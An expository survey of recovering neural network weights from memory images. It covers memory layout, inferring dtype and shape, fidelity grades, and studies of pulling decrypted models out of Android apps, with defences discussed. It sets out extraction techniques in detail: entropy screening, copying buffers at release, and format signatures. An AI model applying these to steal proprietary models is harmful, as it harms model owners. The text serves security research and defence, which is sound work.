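# Locating and reconstructing neural network weights from raw memory images

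## What a memory image holds and what a working model requires

A neural network consists of a sequence of arithmetic operations and a large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. The weights are the expensive part, so developers who ship a network to phones, cars or rented servers often encrypt the file that contains it. Encryption protects the file in storage, but software has to decrypt the weights into memory before an ordinary processor can run the network. *DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this exposure on the Neural Compute Stick 2, a small Intel accelerator that plugs into a host computer. Intel's tools can encrypt a stored model, but the host must decrypt it before use, which leaves a readable copy in the host's memory.

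Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that weights in data centers also sit unencrypted in HBM, the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, even under confidential computing. Confidential computing restricts who may read the memory but does not encrypt its contents, because a GPU reads the weights on every pass through the network and decrypting them each time would slow it too much. Won and colleagues list methods for computing directly on encrypted weights among the possible countermeasures, but these also reduce performance.

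A memory image is a copy of the bytes held in memory at one moment. A thief or an accident investigator might want one. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving car whose network kept learning after the sale, so the manufacturer's file no longer matches it and the only accurate copy is in the car's memory. Both the thief and the investigator must find unlabeled weights in an image that may run to billions of bytes, most of them unrelated to the network. Rehosting, which means loading the recovered network into a new process so that it runs again, requires much more than finding the weights.

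### Memory and addresses

Each byte in main memory has a physical address. The Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* explains that programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones. The operating system divides physical memory into pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes, and maintains page tables that record which physical page corresponds to each virtual page. Neighboring pages in a program's virtual memory can therefore be far apart in physical memory.

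The layout of the weights depends on the kind of image. An image of one process follows virtual addresses, so a long run of weights appears as a long run of bytes. An image of the whole machine follows physical addresses, so the same run may be split into pieces. The largest network that Oygenblik and colleagues recovered had 94,583,573 weights, which at four bytes each take up about 378 megabytes, or about 92,000 pages of 4 KiB. An analyst can put the pages back in order if the image includes intact page tables, but otherwise needs another way to determine the order.

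Decrypted weights usually end up in the heap, the region where a program stores data it creates while running. Linux treats the heap as anonymous memory, which has no file behind it. Linux also keeps copies of recently read files in a page cache. If the model file was encrypted, its cached copy is encrypted too, so one image can contain both a readable and an encrypted copy of the same network.

A GPU normally has its own memory with its own addresses. Jain and colleagues write that a serving program copies the weights from main memory into the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) when it starts, and that they stay there unchanged for as long as the service runs. If a model is too large for one GPU, each device holds only a shard of it. The CPU cannot use a GPU address as an ordinary CPU address, so an address found in an image of main memory may refer to bytes that only a separate image of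 GPU memory contains.

Both kinds of memory also hold leftover data, because freeing a block ordinarily marks it as available without erasing its bytes, which remain until new data overwrites them. On GPUs, PyTorch, one of the two most widely used neural network frameworks, also keeps freed memory in reserve. According to PyTorch's *CUDA semantics*, its allocator does this to reuse the memory quickly, and monitoring tools still count that memory as occupied. *A guide to PyTorch's CUDA Caching Allocator* (zdevito, 2022) adds that the allocator deliberately requests more memory than it needs. For a request of less than one megabyte, it reserves two megabytes, which it can later split among other requests.

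A defender therefore cannot rely on unloading a model alone to remove its weights from memory, and an analyst may find several candidates for the same layer in an image, some of them stale. Oygenblik and colleagues found tensors (the multi-dimensional arrays of numbers in which frameworks store weights) that had the right size and shape but that the program had already discarded.

### What has to accompany the weights

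Suppose an analyst has found every byte of every weight. Several questions are still open, and a wrong answer to any of them can ruin the result:

- the dtype, or number format, of each tensor;
- its shape, the list of its dimensions;
- the order in which its elements lie in memory;
- the layer each tensor belongs to, and how the layers connect;
- the operations that the network performs with and between the tensors;
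- the form in which the network expects its input.

A working model also requires the correct element order, which is easy to overlook. Memory is one long sequence, so software must flatten a table of numbers to store it. Row-major order stores the table row by row, and column-major order stores it column by column. Frameworks also differ in which dimension comes first. TensorFlow, the other leading framework, puts the filters of an image-processing layer (small grids of weights that the network slides across a picture) in the last dimension, so neighboring numbers in memory belong to different filters. PyTorch puts the filters first, which keeps the numbers of each filter together. Reading one layout as the other preserves the values but puts almost all of them in the wrong place.

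The operations are harder still, because many of them leave no trace in the weights. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) write a layer as g(A·a + B), where a is the layer's input, A its weights, B its learned biases, and g a fixed non-linear function. Training sets A and B, but the designer chooses g in code, and g typically has no numbers of its own to find. Neither does pooling, which shrinks an image by summarizing neighboring values. When Oygenblik and colleagues recovered an image classifier called VGG16 from PyTorch, they counted 38 layers but only 34 pointers to data on the GPU, because steps such as pooling have no weights.

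A network is unusable without the correct input processing, which is separate from the network itself. An image classifier may require images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color channels in a particular order and values in a particular range. A language model takes integers, which a separate component called the tokenizer produces by splitting text into fragments and replacing each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses each number to select a row from its first table of weights, so even a perfectly recovered model produces nonsense if the tokenizer is wrong.

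### Serialized and live models

A serialized model is a model written as one block of bytes in a file format, and it includes much of this metadata. Safetensors, a format from the AI company Hugging Face, is a simple example. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes a header that gives the name, dtype, shape and position of every tensor, followed by the numbers in row-major order without gaps. An intact block is enough to answer the first three questions on the list, but the format stores no program code, so the operations have to come from elsewhere.

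Other formats store more information. GGUF, a format for running language models on ordinary computers, is meant to contain "all the information needed to load a model", according to GGML, the project behind it. Mintlify's *gguf format* lists common entries including the architecture, the number of layers, the number of attention heads (parallel units within a layer) and the type of tokenizer. But the architecture entry is only a name, such as "llama", so the loading software must already contain the matching operations. The OpenVINO format in the experiment by Won and colleagues uses a text file to describe the layers and their connections, and a second file to hold the weights in order from the first layer to the last.

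When a program loads a model, it splits this block into separate objects for metadata and weights, linked by addresses. Oygenblik and colleagues trace these links for one layer in TensorFlow. The layer object records the layer's type and points to a tensor object. The tensor object records the shape and points to a buffer object, which holds the address of the raw numbers on the GPU. These addresses are valid only within the original process, because operating systems randomize memory locations each time a program starts. Some links are missing because the Python part of the framework does not always hold a direct pointer to the numbers.

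Researchers disagree about how much this scattering protects a model. Oygenblik and colleagues found only consecutive buffers of raw numbers on the GPU, and consider it impossible to tell where tensors begin and end there without the records in main memory. Jain and colleagues argue that the lack of those records hardly matters in an unprotected system, because frameworks place weights in large contiguous regions and read them in a predictable order, which lets an observer infer layer boundaries and shapes. They disagree partly because they consider attackers who see different things. Some of the earlier work that Jain and colleagues cite relied on watching data travel to the GPU, which reveals order over time, whereas a single memory image shows only placement. Raw GPU memory seems ambiguous in general, but the ambiguity shrinks quickly for someone who can guess which family of models is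 running.

### One tensor, several readings

Oygenblik and colleagues use MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, as an example. The weights in its first layer form a tensor of shape 3×3×3×32, with 32 filters that each cover three by three pixels in three color channels. Stored as 32-bit floats, these 864 weights take up 3,456 bytes.

Nothing in those 3,456 bytes marks them as 32-bit floats. They could equally be 1,728 16-bit numbers or 3,456 8-bit numbers. The size doesn't rule out either reading, since 1,728 is 3×3×3×64 and 3,456 is 3×3×3×128, both plausible weight counts for a first convolutional layer that takes a color image.

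Knowing the dtype does not determine the shape. Because 864 equals 2⁵ × 3³ and has 24 divisors, 864 elements can be arranged in rows and columns in 24 ways. With four dimensions, some of which may equal one, there are 1,120 arrangements. Most would make no sense in a network, but 3×3×6×16, 3×3×12×8 and 27×32 all could. The memory block around the tensor is also an unreliable guide, because PyTorch's allocator rounds requests up to multiples of 512 bytes. A tensor of this size would occupy 3,584 bytes, of which the last 128 could contain anything.

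Evidence about dtype comes from the way computers write fractions. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction, and for ordinary values these combine as

value = ±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − bias),

where the bias is a constant of the format. The exponent sets the rough size of the number, and the fraction fills in the detail. A 32-bit float has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The format bfloat16, popular for large models, keeps the eight exponent bits and cuts the fraction to seven. The older 16-bit format, float16, has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Models typically come in one of these three formats, according to *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing weights.

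Take a single weight of 0.05, stored as a 32-bit float with its lowest byte first, as is usual. The same four bytes give very different numbers under other formats:

| Format assumed | Elements in 3,456 bytes | A plausible shape | Reading of the four bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 864 | 3×3×3×32 | 0.05 |
| float16 | 1,728 | 3×3×3×64 | −19.2 and 1.32 |
| bfloat16 | 1,728 | 3×3×3×64 | about −107 million and 0.0498 |
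| 8-bit integer | 3,456 | 3×3×3×128 | −51, −52, 76 and 61 |

Won and colleagues observed that the weights of most trained models fall between −5 and +5, with the great majority much closer to zero, so a weight of −107 million is implausible. One such value is weak evidence that the data is being read in the wrong format, but a tensor contains hundreds or millions of values, and the wrong format produces implausible ones throughout the tensor.

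Research on compression shows how few exponent values most weights use. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LCT*, examined the six largest groups of weights in Nemotron-H-8B, a language model stored in bfloat16. In each group, nine to eleven of the 256 possible values of the eight-bit exponent accounted for at least 99% of the weights. *ZipServ* (2026) reports that the seven most common exponents covered over 95% of weights in models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that only about 40 exponent values occurred, while the sign and fraction bits looked nearly random. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) extends the finding to image generators and to models that combine text with images.

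Each exponent step doubles the magnitude, so ten neighboring exponents cover about a thousandfold range. Weights that cluster around zero mostly fall within such a range. In memory, a byte that varies little therefore recurs among bytes that look random, every two bytes for bfloat16 and every four for 32-bit floats.

The repeating pattern suggests a dtype but doesn't prove that the numbers are weights, because Zhu and colleagues also found concentrated exponents in activations, the intermediate results that a network computes for each input. Integers have no exponent field, so they don't produce this pattern. Quantized weights, which are stored in fewer bits than were used in training, usually also need separate scale factors to be interpreted.

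Above all, the pattern of exponent values doesn't indicate a tensor's shape. The count of each value doesn't depend on how the elements are arranged, so a 27×32 table has the same counts as a 3×3×3×32 tensor with the same contents. The shape has to be worked out from metadata or from how layers fit together. If a layer has 32 filters, the next one normally takes 32 input channels, which rules out many combinations of shapes that look plausible individually.

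### Grades of recovery

Researchers use "recovered" for results of very different quality. Jagielski and colleagues created the usual scale for a different setting, in which an attacker can only send inputs to a model and observe its outputs. O denotes the original model and Ô the copy.

Exact recovery means that the recovered model Ô has the same architecture and weights as the original model O. Functionally equivalent recovery requires only that Ô(x) = O(x) for every input x. High-fidelity recovery requires close agreement on inputs from a chosen distribution, which Jagielski and colleagues measure as the share of inputs that both models label the same way. Task-accuracy recovery requires the recovered model to give correct answers about as often as the original, or more often, even if the two models disagree on individual inputs.

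Accuracy and fidelity are easy to confuse. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 90% of a set of images. If they fail on different images, they agree on only 80%. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that one is a copy of the other, whereas high fidelity means that the copy repeats the original's mistakes. Fidelity matters to an investigator looking for a hidden flaw in a particular model, and to an attacker who wants to craft misleading inputs on the copy and use them against the original.

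The exact weights of many networks cannot be recovered from outputs alone. This includes networks built on the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Jagielski and colleagues point out that doubling all the weights and the bias that feed into one neuron, then halving the weights that lead out of it, leaves the outputs unchanged. Reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change the outputs either. An observer of inputs and outputs can at best identify a large family of equivalent networks. Even that can be infeasible in the worst case, because Jagielski and colleagues constructed small two-layer networks for which the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the network's width.

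Training an imitation does not reproduce the original model exactly. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the best imitation reached only 93.4% fidelity, even though the attacker had all the original training data and settings.

These limits do not apply to a memory image, because it contains the specific weights the network was using, in their specific order. In principle it can yield the exact model, but the grade reached depends on the state of the image and its metadata. Flipped bits may reduce an exact copy to a high-fidelity one. If a shape is wrong or an operation is missing, the model may not work even when every weight is correct. Success is hard to confirm too, because Jagielski and colleagues also showed that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is computationally intractable in general, even with both sets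 of weights. An experimenter who has the original can compare the weights directly, but an investigator without it has to test the recovered model on sample inputs, which measures fidelity or accuracy only on those inputs.

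## Decrypted models captured from Android apps: the ModelXtractor study

Phone apps are the simplest setting for recovering a model from memory. An app usually decrypts its model as one serialized block, so the names, shapes and dtypes are still attached to the weights. In the first large study of how well apps protect these models, *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and Lu (2020) analyzed 46,753 Android apps from three app stores and found 1,468 that run machine learning models on the phone. In 602 of those (41%), the models had no protection, so anyone could get the model file by unpacking the app. The final version appeared at USENIX Security in August 2021, but the 2020 version already gave the same counts, so the apps were collected in early 2020 or before.

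The study used two tools. ModelXRay inspects an app's files and estimates which models are encrypted. ModelXtractor searches the running app's memory for decrypted copies, on a phone the analyst owns. Sun and colleagues kept both tools simple to find out what a knowledgeable but not especially skilled thief could do, and they regard their results as a conservative estimate of the problem.

### Estimating which models are encrypted

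ModelXRay searches an app's compiled libraries for words that identify a machine learning framework, such as "tensorflow" or "caffe", and then looks for files that could be models. File names alone do not reliably identify models. In a sample that Sun and colleagues checked by hand, 24 apps followed no clear naming convention, and the most common suffix in both Google Play and the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant was the generic ".bin".

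The tool then measures the entropy of each candidate file, which indicates how evenly the file uses the 256 possible byte values:

H = −Σ p(b) × log₂ p(b),

where p(b) is the share of the file's bytes that have the value b. A file that repeats a single byte has an entropy of 0 bits per byte, and a file that uses all 256 values equally often has 8. Encryption makes data look random, which brings the entropy close to 8. Unencrypted models from 360 Mobile Assistant typically measured between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues set the threshold for encryption at 7.99, the average of ten encrypted models they had sampled.

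Unencrypted weights have an entropy below 8 bits per byte because their exponents cluster around a few values. In a 32-bit float, most of the exponent is in one of the four bytes. If that byte took only eight values, equally often, and the other three bytes were random, the file would have an entropy of about 7.45 bits per byte, close to the top of the range that Sun and colleagues observed.

Compression also produces high entropy. ModelXRay excludes compressed files by their type and by the standard markers at their beginning, but it would still mistake an unfamiliar compression format for encryption. It would also tend to count the smallest encrypted models as unprotected. The tool considers files from 8 KB upward, and a file that short is unlikely to contain all 256 byte values equally often, even if its bytes are random. Files of random bytes average about 7.98 bits of entropy per byte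 at 8 KB and reach 7.99 only at about 18 KB.

An earlier survey, *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), instead counted a model as encrypted if the framework's own software could not parse it, which was true of 23 of the 120 models assessed. Sun and colleagues object that parsing also fails on custom formats and on files that bundle several models. Their own test, however, classes a model in a secret but unencrypted format as unprotected, so some of the 602 apps may have been harder to steal from than the 41% suggests.

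To check how many apps ModelXRay misses, Sun and colleagues ran it on 219 apps known to use machine learning and 219 known not to. It raised no false alarms but missed 30 apps because their frameworks were not in its keyword list. They report a miss rate of 6.8%, which is 30 out of all 438 apps, but ModelXRay missed 13.7% of the apps that use machine learning. The true number of apps with on-device models was therefore probably above 1,468. The tool also found 109 apps that contained a machine learning library but no model. These apps have to download the model after installation, so a scan of the installation package cannot show whether it arrives encrypted.

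Protection varied widely between stores, according to the counts on the conference slides of Sun and colleagues:

| App store | Apps collected | Apps with on-device models | Apps that encrypt models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 47 (26%) |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 78 (49%) |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 741 (66%) |
| Total | 46,753 | 1,468 | 866 (59%) |

The paper reports 59% for Tencent's store, which does not match the count of 78 apps. Much of the difference between stores probably comes from commercial suppliers. SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face-recognition software to app developers, offers encryption with its products, and 79% of the apps built on its framework used protected models. The figure was around 20% for apps using TensorFlow or NCNN, Tencent's framework for phones.

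### The moment of capture

An app with an encrypted model reads the model file, decrypts it into a buffer (a block of memory set aside for it) and passes the buffer to the framework, which uses the contents to set up the live model. The app later releases the buffer so that other data can use the space.

ModelXtractor inserts monitoring code into the app to copy the model. It can copy the buffer when the decryption function finishes or when the framework loads the model, or copy the entire heap while the model is in use. By default, it copies the buffer just before the program releases it, with a variant for apps that manage memory in their own way.

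Of these events, memory release worked best, partly because nearly all programs release memory through the same few system functions, whatever framework they use. Each framework has its own loading and decryption functions, which Sun and colleagues had to identify by hand and which developers can disguise. A copy made during decryption may also contain only part of the model, but by the time of release the app has decrypted and loaded all of it.

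The method also depends on the app leaving the decrypted model in the buffer until release. If the app overwrites the model as soon as the framework has finished with it, the copy made at release will contain nothing useful. Most of the apps whose models were extracted left them decrypted in memory until release, and Sun and colleagues point out that this gives a thief a long time to copy them. The bytes may survive even longer, since releasing a buffer does not ordinarily erase it.

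Capture at release fails if the app never releases the buffer during the test, if it uses its own memory functions, or if the model runs in JavaScript, which reclaims memory on its own schedule. For such apps, Sun and colleagues used the copy of the whole heap, which is a true memory image. In this image the model lies among everything else the app has stored, with nothing to mark its boundaries. The other methods mostly avoid this problem because a captured buffer has a known size and usually holds little besides the model.

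### Telling a model from other data

Even at release, most buffers are unrelated to machine learning, so ModelXtractor has to identify the relevant ones. It searches for content signatures, which are words that commonly occur in models, and encoding signatures, which are byte patterns that a file format always produces. If the format is unknown, the tool compares the buffer's size with that of the encrypted file.

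The content signatures are layer names such as "relu" and "conv1", a common name for a convolution layer. They work because Protobuf, a general-purpose Google format that TensorFlow and several other frameworks use to store models, keeps text as readable characters. Developers who encrypt the whole file have little reason to rename the layers inside it, so the names are readable again once the file is decrypted.

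The same words also occur in places that contain no weights. A framework's own code includes the names of the operations it supports, and Caffe, an older framework, describes a network's layers in a separate text file. A layer name is therefore a reason to look more closely at a buffer. A buffer without layer names may still hold a model, since Xu and colleagues note that NCNN can convert models into a binary form with all the text removed.

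Encoding signatures are harder to remove, because the loading software depends on them. A Protobuf file is a series of fields, each introduced by a key that combines the field's number with a code for its type:

key = 8 × field number + type code.

A typical model begins with its name. The name is field 1 and text has type code 2, so the key is 10, or 0A in hexadecimal. (Sun and colleagues describe the name as field 0, but their formula would then give a key of 2.) This signature helps locate the start of the model in a buffer.

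A single byte is weak evidence, however. In random data, one byte in 256 equals 0A on average, so a megabyte contains about 4,000 of them. Ordinary text contains many more, because the same byte marks the end of a line. The signature is useful only in a buffer that other evidence, such as layer names, has already singled out.

TensorFlow Lite, the version of TensorFlow for phones, has a more distinctive signature. Its model files contain a four-character version label, "TFL2" or "TFL3", which is unlikely to occur by chance at a given position. The label can still appear without a model, because the framework's code must contain it to check for it.

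Neither format normally records the file's total length at its beginning, so the end of the model also has to be found from other information. When the buffer is released, that information is the buffer's size, which the program had to specify when it requested the memory. A heap image does not provide this size. In *SoK*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried ModelXtractor on newer apps and found it hard to determine where a model began and ended by searching for keywords such as "TFL3".

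Size matching requires no knowledge of the format. Programmers almost always request a buffer as large as the encrypted file, because common encryption methods barely change the data's length and this saves them from calculating the exact size. Sun and colleagues found the match fairly reliable in practice. A file's length in bytes is fairly specific, so an unrelated buffer will rarely have the same length by coincidence.

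But the app may have read the encrypted file into a buffer of the same size before decrypting it, and that buffer matches equally well. The entropy test can tell the two buffers apart, since only the encrypted copy should measure close to 8. The size comparison also fails if the developer compressed the model before encrypting it, because the buffer holding the decompressed model will be larger than the file.

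Signatures and sizes only identify candidates. To confirm a model, Sun and colleagues cut the buffer at the apparent start, ran a decoder for the format and inspected the result by hand. Decoding is a much stricter test than finding a signature because each field determines where the next one begins, so a wrong starting point usually garbles the later fields. A result with sensible layer names and tensors of the right length is very unlikely to be an accident.

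A model with damaged weights can decode without an error, because almost any four bytes form a valid 32-bit float. Models in a proprietary format with no public decoder cannot be checked this way at all. Sun and colleagues list 15 extracted models in detail and give the format of three as unknown. The evidence for those three is weaker than for the ten in Protobuf, whose layers a standard decoder can display.

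### How many models ModelXtractor recovered

Sun and colleagues tried ModelXtractor on 82 of the 866 apps that encrypted their models. They got the machine learning function to run in 29 of these and extracted models from 18. Their slides give the results by framework:

| Framework | Apps in which the function ran | Apps with models extracted |
|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | 16 | 11 |
| TensorFlow | 3 | 3 |
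| TensorFlow Lite | 2 | 2 |
| Caffe | 3 | 1 |
| NCNN | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 2 |

The columns add up to 30 and 19, both one more than the stated totals, as would happen if one app used two frameworks.

The study's best-known figure, given in the abstract by Sun and colleagues, is that models could be extracted from 66% of apps with encrypted models. However, 18 of 29 is 62%. The 66% may come from the 19 in the table, since 19 of 29 is 66%. More importantly, the percentage covers only the 29 apps in which a model ran, not all 866 apps with encrypted models, and later work often omits this condition. *NeuroDeX* (2025), for example, cites 66% as the share of protected apps from which models can be extracted.

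In the other 53 apps, the function never ran during the two hours that Sun and colleagues allowed for each app. Some apps required a phone number or a bank account in a particular country, which would not stop a bank's actual customers. Others loaded a model only after the user had reached a certain feature. These cases are not evidence for or against encryption, because an app that never loads its model never decrypts it.

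The remaining 11 apps did run a model that ModelXtractor failed to capture, so they are the better guide to what prevents capture. Five used SenseTime, three NCNN, two Caffe and one another framework. NCNN is the only named framework from which the tool recovered nothing, possibly because of a format mismatch. Sun and colleagues list NCNN among the frameworks that use Protobuf, whereas Xu and colleagues say it uses a custom format. If Xu and colleagues are right, the Protobuf signatures would have missed those models, and stripping the layer names would have removed the tool's other clue. This is a guess, since only three of the apps used NCNN.

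The sample was not random either. Sun and colleagues chose apps whose models many other apps shared, tried to cover different frameworks, and prioritized models that were easy to trigger. SenseTime's framework accounted for 55 of the 82 apps. Even for a random sample, 18 successes in 29 attempts would be compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 77%. The result shows that simple methods often worked against encrypted models, but it is a poor estimate of how often they would have worked across all 866 apps.

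Many more than 18 apps were affected, because developers buy the same models from the same suppliers. Sun and colleagues compared the encrypted files by hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical files, and found the extracted models in 347 apps. That is 40% of the apps with encrypted models, although the paper gives 43%. They did not repeat the extraction in each app, since one decrypted copy exposes the model in all of them. The most widely shared file, a SenseTime model that checks whether a live person is in front of the camera, was in 81 apps.

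Of the 15 models listed in detail, 12 came from buffers that the app was about to release. The other three came from a copy made when the model was loaded, a copy made when it was decrypted, and a memory dump. The 15 models ranged from 60 KB to 20 MB, much smaller than current language models, and most detected, tracked or verified faces. Models this small fit easily in a single buffer, which suits ModelXtractor's approach.

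### Apps with additional protection

A few developers did more than encrypt the model file. One app, which arranged personal loans, contained two encrypted model files, but ModelXtractor captured six models from its memory. One of the encrypted files was 1.3 MB, and a buffer of the same size appeared to be its decrypted version. This buffer held an archive of several smaller files, at least one of which was still encrypted. Sun and colleagues then found a second buffer, the same size as this inner file (246 KB), that contained a readable model. The developer had encrypted each model, packed them together and encrypted the package.

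The second round of encryption did not protect the models in use, because the app had to undo both rounds before running them. It did expose a limitation of size matching, which is that each layer of packing requires a new comparison. The first match correctly identified a buffer holding the decrypted contents of the outer file, but an analyst who stopped there would have had only an archive of unreadable files.

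Another app used text-recognition software from Anyline, which encrypted its code as well as its models. The app ran the models in an embedded web browser, with JavaScript that it decrypted only at run time. Capture at release failed. Sun and colleagues then searched an image of the heap, identified the TensorFlow models by their unchanged Protobuf format and decoded their weights. The encrypted code made it harder to work out when and where the app decrypted its models, but searching the heap does not require knowing that.

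In the third case, a malware detector used a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to judge apps by more than a thousand features, such as the permissions they request. The developer left the model unencrypted but encrypted the list of features. This could have protected the model, which is useless without the correct input format, but the app had to decrypt the list before using it, and Sun and colleagues captured it at that point.

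### Erasing buffers and other defenses

The most direct response to the 12 captures at release is to erase the decrypted model before releasing its buffer, usually by overwriting it with zeros. This takes little time. Nayan and colleagues measured about 0.02 seconds to decrypt a 1 MB model on a Pixel 6, and overwriting the same megabyte is far simpler. A compiler may remove the overwrite as unnecessary if the program never reads the buffer again, but programming languages and operating systems offer functions that prevent this.

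However, every readable copy has to be erased. In the loan app, that would include the unpacked archive and the buffers for the individual models. The framework may also have made its own copies, which the app's developer cannot easily reach.

Erasing shortens the time a complete serialized model is in memory, but it cannot remove the weights the live model is using. If a framework copies the weights into its own objects, an app can erase the decrypted file soon after loading. A thief would then have to reassemble the model from those scattered objects, a harder problem that later researchers took up. TensorFlow Lite reads weights directly from the serialized block, so the block has to remain intact while the model is in use. Erasing also doesn't stop a thief from copying the model during decryption or loading. The 12 apps would have defeated ModelXtractor's default method, but probably not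 all of its alternatives.

Custom formats and stripped layer names make a model harder to recognize and read after it has been captured. Sun and colleagues warn that documentation can leak and that a patient attacker can work out a format. Someone who has the app's own library may not need to understand the format, since the library can load the model as it is. These measures still make theft harder. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defenses on phones, that stealing models remains "far from trivial" because developers may use their own encryption and frameworks.

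Sun and colleagues consider secure hardware the most promising protection. Many phones have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor whose memory other software cannot read. A model decrypted and run entirely inside it would never appear in the app's own memory. But these environments have limited computing resources and no easy access to the phone's GPU, which 797 of the 1,468 apps (54%) used to speed up their models. Huang and colleagues still describe existing defenses as partial, and say they reduce performance and make deployment harder.

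Before publication, Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major companies whose models had leaked, including Google, Facebook, Tencent and SenseTime. Five replied. Of the four that stored models unencrypted, one had not known that the models could leak and another had not understood the consequences. The other two knew of the risk but had no practical solution. One was waiting for hardware that could encrypt models securely, and the other assumed that users might obtain some of the model data but could not make practical use of it. The fifth company, which did encrypt its models, began internal discussions about stronger protection and sought outside help.

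Unprotected models remained common after the study. Nayan and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the original study, ran ModelXRay on about 210,000 app packages dating from 2020 onward. They found that 49% of the models were unprotected, or 34% when they counted identical models only once. They also made ten attempts to extract models with ModelXtractor and recovered no complete, usable model, although *THEMIS* (2025) treats it as an established tool for stealing models.

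## Why captured mobile models often fail to run: later studies

*THEMIS* reports that ModelXtractor's method of copying decrypted models from memory failed on nearly half of the encrypted models in a pilot test on several apps. In their survey, Huang and colleagues distinguish between reaching a model on a phone and recovering a complete model that someone can reuse.

THEMIS is a tool for app stores that adds watermarks to the models in apps developers have already submitted. A watermark is a hidden mark that can later prove ownership. THEMIS has to alter the model and put it back into the app, so it needs a copy that runs. Sun and colleagues had used a weaker standard, counting a model as extracted once they had decoded it and inspected the result.

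### Missing metadata and empty buffers

*THEMIS* gives two reasons for the failures. The first is that captured models often lacked some or all of their input and output metadata, including how to prepare an input and interpret the result.

The shape and dtype of the input tensor don't specify how the input must be preprocessed. For example, if a model takes an image as 224×224×3 floats, a pixel with a brightness of 128 out of 255 becomes 0.502 when the values are scaled from 0 to 1, but 0.004 when they are scaled from −1 to 1. The model runs with either version, and you can't tell from the output that the scaling was wrong. The output is also hard to interpret, because a list of four numbers means little without the names of the four categories.

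The second reason is that some apps decrypt their models with functions the capture tool doesn't recognize, so the tool copies a buffer that the app never filled with the decrypted model. Such a capture contains no weights, so adding metadata cannot repair it. Because developers can write their own decryption functions, the THEMIS researchers considered a complete list impractical and concentrated on the metadata.

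The missing information is usually in the app, because the app has to prepare the input and interpret the output. THEMIS therefore records the data that the app exchanges with model-related functions while the model runs. If any of that data is TensorFlow Lite metadata, the tool adds it to the captured model. It then runs the completed model on random data. This test can reveal a damaged or incomplete network but not wrong input scaling, because the output for random input is meaningless whether or not the scaling is correct.

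For the main experiment, the researchers collected 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 that used TensorFlow Lite. These contained 1,345 readable models and only 21 encrypted ones. *THEMIS* reports that ModelXtractor's method recovered seven of the encrypted models (33.33%) and the new tool recovered 19 (90.48%). Both used the same kind of memory capture, so the 12 additional models suggest that missing metadata caused most of the failures. One of the 19 was a 26.7 MB model for recognizing skin cancer. The copy captured from a released buffer had incomplete metadata, and tracing the app supplied what was missing.

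With 21 models, the results are compatible with true success rates of about 17% to 55% for the older method and 71% to 97% for THEMIS. This is convincing evidence that THEMIS succeeds more often, but the sample is too small to establish exact rates. The older method's 33% success rate also does not prove that apps had become harder to attack since the original study, because that study sampled different apps and did not require the models to run.

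*THEMIS* also reports that 327 of the 403 apps (81.14%) still worked after the tool replaced a model with a watermarked version. This percentage is better known, but it is not a recovery rate, since most of those models were never encrypted.

### Running the model inside its own app

An analyst who only wants a model's outputs can avoid the metadata problem, because the app already contains code that decrypts the model, prepares its input and reads its output. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2024) reuses this code. It identifies the part of an app that runs the model and calls that code with the analyst's own input, while the model stays inside the installed app.

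Ren and colleagues started with 427,471 popular free apps from Google Play, as of September 2021. They identified 2,207 that appeared to run machine learning on the phone, then installed and tried each one by hand. They removed apps that crashed, had unreadable code or offered no recognizable machine learning function, which left 1,511. The tool succeeded on 1,250 of these (82.73%).

Success meant that the reused code returned the result that the app itself gave for the same input. For a face detector, for example, the coordinates of the box around the face had to match, and even a small difference counted as a failure. This is a demanding test of fidelity, although it covers only the inputs tried. Ren and colleagues break the result down by how the apps stored their models:

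| Model storage | Apps tested | Apps successfully reused |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, standard format | 401 | 274 (68%) |
| Custom format | 1,025 | 940 (92%) |
| Encrypted | 85 | 38 (45%) |
| Total | 1,511 | 1,250 (83%) |

(The three rows add up to 1,252. A finer breakdown of the readable models gives 272, which would make the total correct.)

Custom formats were no obstacle, since each app's own code could read its format. Apps with custom formats did better than those with standard ones. The reason is less clear, but many custom formats may come from commercial suppliers whose software appears in several apps, so a method that works on one app also works on others. Ren and colleagues attribute most failures to limitations of their analysis tools. In two cases they had no suitable input, because one app analyzed electrocardiograms and the other road conditions.

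The 82.73% cannot be compared directly with the 2021 study's results because the two studies counted different things. Sun and colleagues counted apps from which they obtained a copy of a model, and all of those apps encrypted their models. Ren and colleagues counted apps whose machine learning function they could operate, and only 85 of the 1,511 encrypted their models. Among encrypted cases, Ren and colleagues succeeded with 38 of 85 and Sun and colleagues with 18 of 29, but the two studies still defined success differently. DeMistify can succeed without anyone seeing a model's weights. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) obscures this difference by describing the tool as both extracting and reusing models.

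An attacker who can run a model without having its weights still benefits, because they can query it without limit. In one test, Ren and colleagues used an app's answers to train an imitation of its smile detector, then altered images to mislead the imitation. When they trained the imitation on 3,000 images, 11% of the altered images also misled the original. With 24,000 training images, 42% did.

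### Models that are readable in storage

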